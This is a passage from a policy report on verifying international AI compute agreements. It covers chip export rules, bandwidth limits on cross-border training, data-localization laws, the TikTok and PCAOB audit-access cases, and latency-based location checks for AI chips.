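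The rule has two weak points. First, it exempts commercial recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. These systems can run on the same chips as language models, and a provider renting out bare machines has little way of telling which it is hosting. Second, the rule's legal basis is in doubt. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's assertions about earlier data centre deployments "contestable", and a court may eventually have to decide how far a power over goods extends to what people do with them remotely. The Senate bill would remove most of that doubt.

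The first effects came before any enforcement. Chinese companies had been rushing to secure Nvidia capacity abroad the week before, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). Afterwards, lenders delayed or reviewed four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Faisal (2026) in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, which adds that no deal has been reported cancelled. Banks want export-control clauses before they lend, which gives them a reason to ask who the tenants are. They may prove better at this than the data centres, because their own money is at risk.

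Washington also relies on customer checks inside China. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows some chip sales there if the buyer screens its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. US officials cannot easily find out whether a data centre behind China's firewall is screening its customers.

### How much of a training job has to cross the border

A job like the one in Malaysia depends very little on the network. Sending the 80 terabytes of data would take a little over a week at 1 Gbit/s, 74 days at 100 Mbit/s, and 20 years at 1 Mbit/s, but flying it there took a few hours. The engineers' instructions are a few kilobytes of text, which any working connection can carry, and engineers who travel with the data don't need a connection. They can also carry the finished weights home.

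A narrow border therefore would not have prevented this training run. Cutting the connection halfway through would not have stopped it either, because the chips would have kept working. A government that wants to stop its companies from training abroad would do better to monitor payments and travel than to filter traffic, and the host government can order the data centre to switch the machines off.

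### One training run at several sites

Network speed matters when chips in different places work on the same model. During training, each group of chips processes a different batch of data and works out how every weight should change. The groups must then combine their changes, or their copies of the model drift apart. Because the changes cover every weight, each exchange can be as large as the model. In ordinary training the chips do this after every step, perhaps every ten seconds, which is possible inside a building because the cables are very fast.

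Researchers have found ways to train a model across several sites while exchanging much less data. A Google DeepMind team published one method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for around 500 steps before the sites average their changes. The team tested it only on small models. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The company also compressed the changes before sending them. It reported that the chips spent between 83% and 96% of their time computing, depending on how far apart they were.

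The table shows how long two sites would take to exchange a 1-terabyte update, assuming ten-second steps, links that are equally fast in both directions, and chips that sit idle during the exchange.

| Link between the sites | Time for one exchange | Time spent computing if the sites exchange after every step | Time spent computing if they exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 0.01% | 6% |
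| 1 Gbit/s | 2 hours 13 minutes | 0.1% | 38% |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 1.2% | 86% |

With many sites, an efficient exchange takes nearly twice as long. Compressing the data shortens it, and chips can also keep working on the next round while the data is moving. Both methods reduce the model's quality, as does waiting longer between exchanges, and we can't infer from a 10-billion-parameter run how large the loss would be at a trillion parameters.

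On these assumptions, if a country limited a site's total foreign traffic to 100 Mbit/s, training a trillion-parameter model across the border would be far too slow to be practical. The limit would have to apply to the whole site, since a hundred connections at 100 Mbit/s add up to 10 Gbit/s. It would not stop the training of smaller models. A 10-gigabyte update takes 13 minutes to exchange at 100 Mbit/s, so the last row of the table also applies to a model with updates of that size, on a link a hundred times slower. Some forms of training need even less bandwidth. In reinforcement learning, distant sites can use a copy of the model to generate practice answers and send back only text, though they need updated weights from time to time.

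A training run shared between Chinese and foreign sites can go only as fast as the slower direction of traffic allows, so the packet loss that Zhu and colleagues measured on the way into China would hamper it. But a state can give its own laboratories a private line, so a slow connection across the border prevents cross-border training only when at least one of the governments involved wants to prevent it.

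The data centre is again a better place to look than the border. Two sites that exchanged a terabyte every 500 training steps over a 10 Gbit/s link would each send about 15 terabytes a day, thousands of times as much as a site that answers a million questions in text. Scher and Thiergart would also physically limit the connections of each group of, say, 128 chips, leaving enough capacity to answer customers but not to send training updates. Installing such limits requires access to the building, but not to the tenant's code.

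Spread-out training is also a hard case for the new US rule, which counts "linked data centers" together when it applies the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked, including through digital links, to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. That description fits a company's own group of sites. It is less clear that it fits ten unrelated providers that each rent 700 H100s to a different front company, since they would be linked only by their tenants' encrypted traffic and would not know that they were part of a larger training run.

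### What national compute programmes would change

AI compute is still concentrated in a few countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States hosted about 75% of the combined performance of 500 large systems, and China about 15%. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide their systems. It also counts chips by location rather than by user, so a cluster in Johor rented to Alibaba counts as Malaysian. University of Oxford researchers counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI, the New York Times reported in 2025.

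Many governments want more AI computing power at home. India has subsidised access to tens of thousands of AI chips for its researchers and start-ups, the EU plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced that South Korea's government and companies would acquire more than 260,000. A national firewall or a localization law strengthens the case for such programmes, because a country that can't count on reaching foreign chips will want its own.

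When states use their own chips, compute providers have fewer foreign tenants, and the remaining ones are easier to check. Identity checks also work better, since a provider can usually look up a domestic company in a familiar register. But when a state's laboratories move from rented chips to the state's own, the verifier loses the foreign provider as a third party that could notice wrong numbers. The side being checked then owns the bills, the access logs and the building.

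The number of places to inspect also rises. An agreement between the United States and China alone could currently give inspectors access to about 90% of the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' data. If 30 more countries each build a few sites with at least 1,000 H100s, enough for a 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP training run, inspectors will need access agreements with all of them or have to accept that a party to the agreement could train there.

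For an agreement on large training runs, the growing number of jurisdictions looks like a bigger problem than foreign tenants. Checks on foreign tenants are imperfect but can draw on records that providers already keep, whereas each new host country has its own secrecy laws and security services, and possibly a closed border. Foreign tenants could become the bigger problem if new host countries joined the agreement as they built data centers. The easiest time to ask them to join is before the chips arrive, while the supplier can still make access for inspectors a condition of sale.

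## Data-localization laws and whether evidence may leave the country

A cloud provider in Shanghai may hold the records a verifier needs, such as chip-hours, electricity readings and customers' names, but could break Chinese law by sending them to Washington. Governments mostly wrote their localization and secrecy laws with consumers, spies and foreign courts in mind, not AI inspections. Whether a law applies to a log depends on what the log contains and who will receive it.

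### China's bar on giving data to foreign authorities

China's Data Security Law took effect in September 2021. *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, defines "data" as any information record in electronic or other form, so it covers an inspector's handwritten notes as well as a server log. Article 36 forbids organisations and individuals to give data stored in mainland China to foreign justice or law enforcement institutions without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Early drafts applied only when a foreign agency had asked for the data. The final text dropped that condition, as the Chinese law firm Global Law Office (2021) points out, so a company can't avoid the ban by volunteering its records.

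The law does not identify the "competent authority", as the US law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) notes, so a company that wants to cooperate may not know whom to ask. It also does not define a law enforcement institution. The US Commerce Department, which investigates breaches of export controls, would surely count. An international inspectorate or a government's AI testing institute might not, but few companies would want to risk a violation to find out. Fines for an unapproved transfer reach 5 million yuan, about $780,000 at the 2021 exchange rate, which a large cloud company could easily pay. But the authorities can also revoke its licences and fine the responsible managers up to 500,000 yuan each.

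Other articles restrict what may go abroad, whoever receives it. Government departments and regions draw up catalogues of "important data", which a company can export only under special rules. Stricter rules apply to "core" data, which concerns national security or the lifelines of the economy. A ministry could add an AI laboratory's chip inventory to a catalogue at any time. The Cybersecurity Law also requires operators of critical infrastructure to store important data and personal information in China. China amended that law in October 2025, most notably to add state support for AI, according to the introduction to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

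The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, contains a similar bar on giving data to foreign authorities. For ordinary transfers abroad, it requires companies to pass a government security assessment, sign a standard contract with the recipient or obtain a certificate. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* relaxed these requirements in March 2024. A company now needs none of the three if it has sent abroad the non-sensitive personal information of no more than 100,000 people since 1 January of the current year, unless it operates critical infrastructure. It needs a contract or certificate for between 100,000 and 1 million people, and the assessment for 1 million or more, or for 10,000 or more if the information is sensitive. Data from trade, manufacturing or academic cooperation can leave freely if it contains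 no personal or important data. Companies need not treat data as important until an authority notifies them or announces that it is.

A Chinese cloud company can therefore send its electricity readings to a customer in Singapore without asking permission, as long as no authority has listed such readings as important. But the easing mainly exempts companies from the ordinary transfer procedures, according to *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows* (2024) on the law blog Inside Privacy. It did not change Article 36, so the company would still need approval to send the same readings to a foreign investigator. *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for practising lawyers, still classes Article 36 as a blocking statute, a law that stops companies from obeying foreign authorities (Chen 2025).

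### Russia, the United States and the European Union

Russia's localization law covers only personal data. Since September 2015, companies that collect the personal data of Russian citizens have had to keep it in databases in Russia, and since July 2025 they may not use a foreign database when they collect it. They can send copies abroad later, but they must first notify Roskomnadzor, which can forbid the transfer.

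Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted certain data deals with China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and with people or companies they control. It applies to commercial transactions involving bulk data on Americans, meaning the genomes of more than 100 people, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, the health or financial records of more than 10,000 people, or combinations of ordinary identifiers for more than 100,000 people. Logs from chips contain none of this data, but a chatbot provider's logs might, since users often ask about their illnesses.

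The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets personal data leave the EU if the European Commission has found the destination's protection adequate, or if safeguards such as standard contracts provide equivalent protection. It also has narrow exceptions, including one for important reasons of public interest. Neither China nor Russia has an adequacy decision. Model weights may fall under the GDPR, because the EU's data protection authorities concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening some of the regulation's core concepts to help AI training. *The internet is breaking up* (Hawkins, 2026) calls this proposal "self-sabotage". The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data in ways that conflict with EU law.

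| Evidence | China | Russia | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity readings, chip inventories | Free to leave unless listed as important; foreign investigators need approval | Outside the localization law | Outside the bulk-data rule | Outside the GDPR; the Data Act may apply |
| Users' questions and account details | Limits that depend on the number of people; foreign investigators need approval | First copy stays in Russia; regulator must know before a transfer | Limits on commercial deals with six countries, above the thresholds | Equivalent protection or a narrow exception |
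| Samples of weights | Approval, and perhaps an export licence under the October 2026 draft | Outside the localization law | Outside the bulk-data rule | Possibly personal data |
| Inspectors' notes and interviews | Approval | Names of Russian staff are personal data | Usually too few people to reach a threshold | Names are personal data |

State secrecy laws apply in addition to data-localization laws, and trade-secret law protects the weights of closed models everywhere. The most important records for checking the size of a training run mostly describe machines, not people, so privacy law is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. In China, the main obstacle is the restriction on who may receive these records.

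### What keeping data at home achieves

Localization is a poor way to keep data out of foreign hands, though governments defend it as one. A company has to obey the governments that have power over it, wherever its servers are. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data in their control even if they store it abroad. In June 2025 a senior Microsoft lawyer in France told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee French data would never reach American authorities without France's consent.

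Russia has had mixed success in making foreign companies store Russians' data in the country. It blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not doing so. Twitter and Facebook also refused, and in 2020 a Moscow court fined each of them 4 million rubles, about $63,000. Both stayed available until the state blocked them in March 2022 over the war in Ukraine.

Data-localization laws make it easier for the host state to access data. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a company owned by the government of Guizhou province, and stored the encryption keys in China as well. If the law keeps a data centre's records inside the country, the host state can read them before a foreign verifier does, decide which ones the verifier sees, and possibly alter them. However, the state can't claim that the records are out of its reach, which is useful if an agreement requires it to produce them.

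### TikTok's outside monitors

The best-documented attempts to let an outsider check where a company's data goes involve the short-video app TikTok. Its parent, ByteDance, is Chinese, and American and European officials feared that Beijing could obtain their citizens' data.

In 2022 TikTok began Project Texas, a programme to reassure the US government. It moved American users' data to servers run by Oracle, an American cloud company, and set up a US subsidiary to control access. Oracle was to inspect the app's source code and monitor the gateways through which data left. The government decided this was not enough. It told a federal court in 2024 that the code had about 2 billion lines, and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. TikTok's engineers would have kept changing the code during that time. In January 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that managers sometimes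 told staff to share data with ByteDance colleagues outside the approved channels. Congress passed a law that spring to force a sale. Since January 2026 a mostly American-owned joint venture has run the US service, and Oracle still audits its security.

In 2023 TikTok announced Project Clover for Europe, with a budget of €12 billion over ten years. It included new data centres in Ireland and Norway, and NCC Group, a British security company, was to monitor the data flows. Meanwhile the Irish Data Protection Commission, TikTok's main privacy regulator in the EU, was investigating transfers to China. In May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, €485 million of it for the transfers and the rest for not properly telling users about them. The transfers consisted of remote access by employees in China to European data stored elsewhere, and TikTok had not shown that the data then had protection equivalent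 to that in the EU. TikTok said it would appeal, and that it had never received a request for European data from the Chinese authorities.

TikTok told the regulator throughout the investigation, which began in September 2021, that it did not store European data on servers in China. In April 2025 it admitted this was wrong. It had discovered in February that some European data had been on Chinese servers, and said it had since deleted the data. The regulator opened a second investigation in July.

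TikTok says Project Clover's monitoring found the error. If so, the monitoring worked, but only about three and a half years into an investigation of the same subject, and the regulator learned of the error two months later, from TikTok. There is no sign that anyone outside the company would otherwise have found it. It is unclear whether TikTok lied, since a company with thousands of engineers may not know where all the copies of its data are. For a verifier, an honest mistake is almost as bad as a lie, because a declaration can be false without the prover knowing it.

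An AI verifier would have an easier task in some ways. TikTok's data leaves in many small, legitimate transfers, and a violation could be a few records among them, whereas stolen weights or a shared training run would stand out from a data centre's normal traffic. But TikTok was paying for its monitors and wanted them to succeed, because its business in two of its largest markets depended on them. A state hiding something would not be so helpful. Both governments also relied on more than flow monitoring. Washington changed who owned the company, and the Irish regulator ordered TikTok to stop the transfers unless it complied within six months.

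### The dispute over audit papers

The dispute over Chinese companies' audit papers is closer to the problem a verifier would face, because American inspectors wanted records that Chinese law prevented them from getting, whereas the TikTok monitors were trying to keep data in the United States.

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of every company listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. To check an audit, inspectors read its working papers, which record what the auditor tested and found. According to the trade magazine The Accountant, Chinese authorities refused to allow this, arguing that inspection by a foreign agency violated China's sovereignty. DLA Piper (2022), a law firm, reports that they also invoked state secrets law. Since 2020, China's Securities Law has forbidden companies to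 send securities documents abroad without official consent. Auditors in China with US-listed clients therefore could not comply with both countries' rules.

To comply with Chinese law, Deloitte's Chinese firm refused in 2011 to give US regulators its papers on Longtop, a software company accused of fraud. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting firms, which ended in 2015 with four of them paying $500,000 each. Accounting Today's *PCAOB Sees Progress in China Inspection Talks* describes negotiations to let Americans observe inspections by Chinese officials. The PCAOB hoped this would build trust, but the talks did not lead to full access.

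Congress applied the pressure in 2020, the year the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee admitted to inventing about $300 million in sales, by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The Act bars a company's shares from trading in the United States if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) finds for three years in a row that it cannot fully inspect the company's auditor. In 2021 the PCAOB made that finding for mainland China and Hong Kong. Mondaq's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations* (2022) estimates that about $1.5 trillion of securities was at risk.

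On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and China's finance ministry. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022), the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its inspectors could see complete audit papers, keep what they needed, and interview anyone involved in the audits. Beijing described the deal differently, so each government could tell its public that it had not given way. In Beijing's account, according to the law firm Jones Day's *US and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022), the PCAOB would receive the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews.

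### What inspectors obtained in Hong Kong

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks from September 2022, more than twice the usual number. They inspected four audits by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and four by PwC in Hong Kong, deliberately choosing types that China had withheld before, such as those of large state-owned companies. According to the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) from that December, inspectors read thousands of pages without redactions. They added three audits after work began, one of them because of a firm's disclosure on the first day. To test whether copies could leave, they requested two batches of documents, one halfway through and one at the end, and both arrived on time. The CSRC also produced every witness the PCAOB had listed.

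Xie, Zhu and Li (2022), in *China sends regulators to Hong Kong to assist U.S. audit inspection*, reported for Reuters that about ten Chinese officials joined the inspection, and that inspectors could view information identifying individuals but not take it away. According to their sources, the audits to be inspected included those of GDS, a data-centre operator. Auditors normally check whether equipment exists and whether customers paid, so GDS's audit papers may well record its servers and tenants. If so, American officials were already reading the kind of evidence an AI verifier would want.

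In its December announcement, the PCAOB (2022) withdrew the finding of obstruction but stressed that it was judging only access and was not vouching for the firms. In the results published the next May, all four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PwC audits had serious deficiencies, according to PCAOB chair Erica Williams, quoted in The Accountant. *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* (Williams, 2023) announced $7.9 million in fines that November and credited the new access for the evidence. Over 1,000 people at PwC Hong Kong had shared answers to internal training tests.

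The PCAOB had wanted access to these audit papers for over a decade, so it had an incentive to declare success, and nobody independent checked its claim that the papers were complete. The problems it found in the audits make a staged inspection less likely, but a file full of sloppy work can still be missing the page that shows fraud. American audit rules reduce this risk by requiring a firm to close its file soon after reporting and to date anything it adds later. A verifier of AI records would need the same protection, because a log that the operator can still edit is weak evidence.

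The arrangement has lasted. The Taipei Times (2023) reported a second round in Hong Kong covering about a dozen companies, including Didi and NetEase. By the end of 2023, the inspected firms audited 99% of the market value concerned, up from 40% after the first year, according to Williams and Accounting Today's *PCAOB uncovers problems in first China and Hong Kong inspections*. The PCAOB speech *Financial Statement Auditors* (September 2025) reported critical findings at every firm inspected. It also said that about 70 mainland Chinese companies had listed in the United States that year, most of them with auditors from outside China. The PCAOB plans to look closely at this, as a verifier should when work moves away from the places it can inspect.

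Inspectors now also work on the mainland. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman watched an inspection in Shanghai, the first mainland visit by a head of the board, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that Washington is reviewing the deal more sceptically. In February the SEC's chair had told senators that Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for a newly appointed board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026).

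The case shows that China will let foreign officials read sensitive records when the consequences of refusing are serious enough. It is a limited guide to AI, partly because the inspections go only one way, and it is hard to picture Washington letting Chinese officials pick files at OpenAI. China also wanted a place on American stock exchanges, which only the United States could offer. Access to advanced chips might be a similar incentive, but only while China can't make enough of its own.

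### Writing a way out into a treaty

The simplest solution on paper is an express exemption, and all four legal systems leave room for one. Under Article 36, Chinese authorities handle foreign requests according to treaties or reciprocity. The US bulk-data rule exempts transfers that an international agreement requires or authorises, and the GDPR and Russia's personal data law both allow for international agreements. A joint statement by two presidents would probably not be enough. The exemption should name the records it covers, the foreign body that may receive them and a single domestic authority that approves transfers, a role the CSRC played in practice for audit papers. It should also protect employees who hand records over and set a deadline after which silence counts as approval. Otherwise a state could comply with the treaty in principle while delaying each request.

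Exempting evidence only from privacy law would leave secrecy law in place. The parties would have to agree on which sites count as military and how to account for the chips in them, since a state could otherwise classify anything it did not want to show.

On-site inspection avoids most export rules because the records stay where they are. It doesn't avoid Article 36, which applies to data stored in China and makes no exception for recipients who are in the country. Viewing the records remotely from abroad wouldn't avoid export rules either, since the Irish regulator treated remote access from China as a transfer. Inspectors also create records, so an agreement should say which notes, photographs and measurements they may take away. At a minimum, it should let them report whether a declaration was correct. The Hong Kong rule on personal information, which let inspectors read it but not keep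 it, would suit users' questions and customers' names.

The least intrusive choice is to let only hashes of the logs leave the country. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so a site that logged 10,000 records a day would send 320 kilobytes a day. A hash is still an "information record" under Chinese law and would need approval if the verifier counts as law enforcement, but officials could approve one standard format in advance. The parties should hash whole log files rather than individual names or phone numbers, because an ordinary graphics card can try every ten-digit phone number within seconds and find the match. Hashes only postpone the legal question, because they can later show that nobody has changed a log, but someone still has to read the log to learn what the chips did.

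The options work best together, with hashes leaving the country every day, inspectors opening a sample of the records on site, and an exemption making both legal. How quickly the verifier can respond when access is refused matters as much. Like the PCAOB, the verifier should decide whether it has access separately from whether the rules were followed. At the end of 2022, Congress cut the time before a trading ban from three years to two. A large training run could finish long before that, so an AI agreement would need a time limit of weeks.

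## Checking where AI chips are when networks are filtered

A verifier can estimate a chip's location without asking anyone for records. A server at a known place sends the chip a short message, times the reply, and calculates the chip's maximum distance from the server. The messages are small enough to cross a border that would delay a large file for months. Timing them is harder because congested or filtered links add delays unrelated to distance. In China, replies to a foreign export-control agency would probably also need approval under Article 36.

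### From a delay to a distance

The check has four steps.

1. A *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, and sends it back. This is a form of *attestation*, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity or state.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied and that nobody prepared the reply in advance. It also records the *round-trip time*, the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply.
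4. The server converts the time into a distance. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, and the message had to go there and back. The chip must therefore lie inside a disk around the server:

radius = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km/s.

A reply after 1 millisecond (ms) puts the chip within about 100 km of the landmark, and a reply after 10 ms puts it within about 1,000 km. After 200 ms the radius reaches 20,000 km, half the Earth's circumference, so the disk covers the whole planet. If several landmarks time the same chip, it must be in the area where all their disks overlap.

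Real connections are slower than this, because cables bend and traffic takes detours. IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives measured delays for three routes in East Asia.

| Route | Round-trip time | Radius of the disk | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka to Tokyo | 9.3 ms | 933 km | about 400 km |
| Osaka to Shanghai | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | about 1,400 km |
| Seoul to Shanghai | 356 ms | 35,600 km | about 900 km |

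Suppose a Japanese company buys a controlled chip for a data centre in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip replies in 9.3 ms, it can't be in China. The disk of possible locations includes part of North Korea, but IAPS thinks a chip there is very unlikely to reply that fast because the country's connections are poor. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the reply takes about 48.5 ms and the disk covers both Japan and much of China. The verifier then can't tell where the chip is, only that its owner hasn't shown that it is in Japan.

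The average delay between Seoul and Shanghai can't be used to locate anything, because it was about the same as the average between Seoul and Bratislava, which is some nine times further away. It may also be out of date, since routes change. But traffic from Osaka reached Shanghai in a seventh of the time, so a verifier can't assume that one figure applies to a whole border.

### Tests on rented chips in 2026

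Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried to locate rented chips without help from the companies renting them out. One test used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with published positions. The devices timed their connections to a server with an Nvidia B200, a recent high-end chip. Of the 169 devices that got an answer, the researchers discarded one because its time was physically impossible for its registered position. The other 168 placed the chip within 44 km of the data centre that the provider had named. The nearest device got its answer in 0.79 ms, which means the server was within 79 km of it. The measurements also ruled out all 11 decoy sites chosen for comparison.

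Another test went much less well. The researchers measured from a rented machine, advertised as being in Sofia, to 48 public reference points, of which 30 gave usable times. The tightest disk had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out nine distant cities, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. They settled the question of the machine's location with other evidence, such as its internet address, which belonged to a Bulgarian telecoms company. A provider that wanted to mislead its customers might be able to arrange such an address too.

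The difference came mostly from how close the landmarks were. Timing an older V100 chip from 167 devices located it only to within 270 km, because the nearest reliable device was further away. Adding distant landmarks helps little, since the smallest disk limits the precision.

These results are encouraging for cooperative sites in well-connected places. But they come from a handful of machines whose owners were not trying to hide anything, and the paper reports no test across a national firewall. The B200's server did not respond to ordinary pings, so the researchers had to time connections to a port that happened to be open. A firewall could block such a port, and a border with an allowlist would block it unless the state had approved the landmarks.

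### Slow replies and landmarks inside the country

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, because the signal can't have travelled faster than light. A slow reply is compatible with almost any location, because the chip may be far away, the link may be congested, or the owner may have delayed the reply. The artificial delays on Iranian connections in May 2026 would have made a chip look farther away than it was, even if its owner was honest.

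A rule based on timing therefore has to require the owner to produce a reply fast enough to rule out the forbidden places. The time allowed depends on how far away the nearest one is. A chip in Gdansk, about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, would have to answer a landmark in the same city within 1 ms. In Seoul, about 600 km from Qingdao on the Chinese coast, 6 ms would be fast enough. A more cautious verifier could use the speed of light in a vacuum, which makes the radius of every disk 50% larger, but IAPS estimates that honest chips might then fail the test more than half the time. Well-resourced owners can also manipulate the delays, so IAPS expects the method to be better at deterring companies that fear exposure than states that don't.

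China's firewall is less of an obstacle to enforcing export controls than it seems. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, the landmarks can be there too, and if the chip has secretly gone to Shenzhen, its owner will find it hard to produce a fast reply. The firewall matters when an agreement covers chips legitimately in China and the verifier wants to confirm they are at their declared sites. Landmarks in Seoul or Osaka are too far away for that even on a perfect connection, because a landmark 900 km from a chip can't narrow its location to a disk with a radius under 900 km.

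Landmarks inside the country would solve the timing problem. A server in Guiyang can time a chip in Guiyang over domestic links and send the result abroad later, since a delay at the border doesn't affect a finished measurement. But the host state's agents can tamper with a server on their own soil. In research that IAPS cites, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. The verifier could put landmarks in its embassy and consulates, where the host can't easily open the machine, though the host would still own the cables outside. The United States has only a few consulates in China, and most large data centres are not close to one. For those data centres, each party could run its own landmarks and investigate whenever the two sets disagree.

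Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. In 2024 IAPS thought that several dozen landmarks worldwide would be enough to keep chips out of restricted countries. A later IAPS estimate, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, was 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Confirming exact sites across a country the size of China would presumably take more servers, but they would still cost little compared with the chips.

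### Who vouches for the chip

Timing a reply is of little use unless the verifier knows which chip sent it. Attestation identifies the chip, but it involves the manufacturer in every check. Only the manufacturer knows which keys it put in which chips, and Nvidia's standard software for checking attestations contacts the company's servers to find out whether a chip's certificate is still valid. If a border filter blocks those servers, the check can fail even when the landmark is reachable.

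Nvidia is building location checks on the same foundation. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's method estimates location from delays to servers that Nvidia runs. Because installation is optional, smugglers won't install the software.

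This arrangement suits an American regulator checking American exports. In an agreement between the United States and China it would be lopsided, since Chinese inspectors checking data centres in Texas would have to rely on Nvidia for the results, and American inspectors would have to rely on Huawei when checking Chinese chips. Manufacturers could reduce the problem by giving both governments every chip's public key, which can check signatures but not create them. Either side could then verify replies without contacting the manufacturer.

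The chip's owner may be able to extract the secret half of the key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its attestation system to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. An owner who extracted the key could use a decoy to answer the challenges while the real chip ran elsewhere. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, report from a workshop of hardware-security researchers that such mechanisms will need protection against physical attacks, possibly by states. Attacks by states matter most for a treaty, because the chip's owner may be a state.

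Tee and Happel suggest identifying a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key. Their program makes the parts of a chip race each other to update a shared counter. The order in which they finish differs from chip to chip and also depends on a number the verifier supplies, so an owner can't record one answer and replay it. They tested 24 rented H200s and matched 98.8% of single runs to the right chip. When they ran the test twice and kept the better match, they identified every chip.

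A sample of 24 chips is very small, and nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints survive transport, ageing or changes in temperature. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the verifier must subtract from the total time to find the signal's travel time. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 ms, the error in the distance would be about 2,900 km. The verifier also needs a fingerprint of each chip taken before its sale or during a visit, so the method can't cover chips already in use unless inspectors record them.

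### China's complaint and the Chip Security Act

China's government has already objected to location tracking in AI chips. At the end of July 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip the company designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors, according to Transformer.

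A timing check needs only to locate a chip, not to shut it down. But the regulator's suspicion was a plausible guess about where American policy might go. The 2024 IAPS report lists "region locking", which disables a chip that can't prove its location, among the steps that regulators could take. The operator of a Chinese data centre that accepted location checks would want a guarantee that region locking would not follow. An agreement would have to provide one, perhaps by banning remote shutdown and letting both sides examine the chips' built-in software.

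The Chip Security Act, a US bill, offers a weaker assurance. Its text says it must not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, according to *The Chip Security Act* by the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill. The bill does not forbid manufacturers from adding either.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version by voice vote on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to act, and the committee's version allows a year. After that, exported advanced chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition, which includes periodic on-site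 audits. The department could therefore carry out the law without measuring how long chips take to reply over a network.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Foster has an interest in saying his bill is practical, but a prototype for the H100 has already run on ordinary Google cloud servers.

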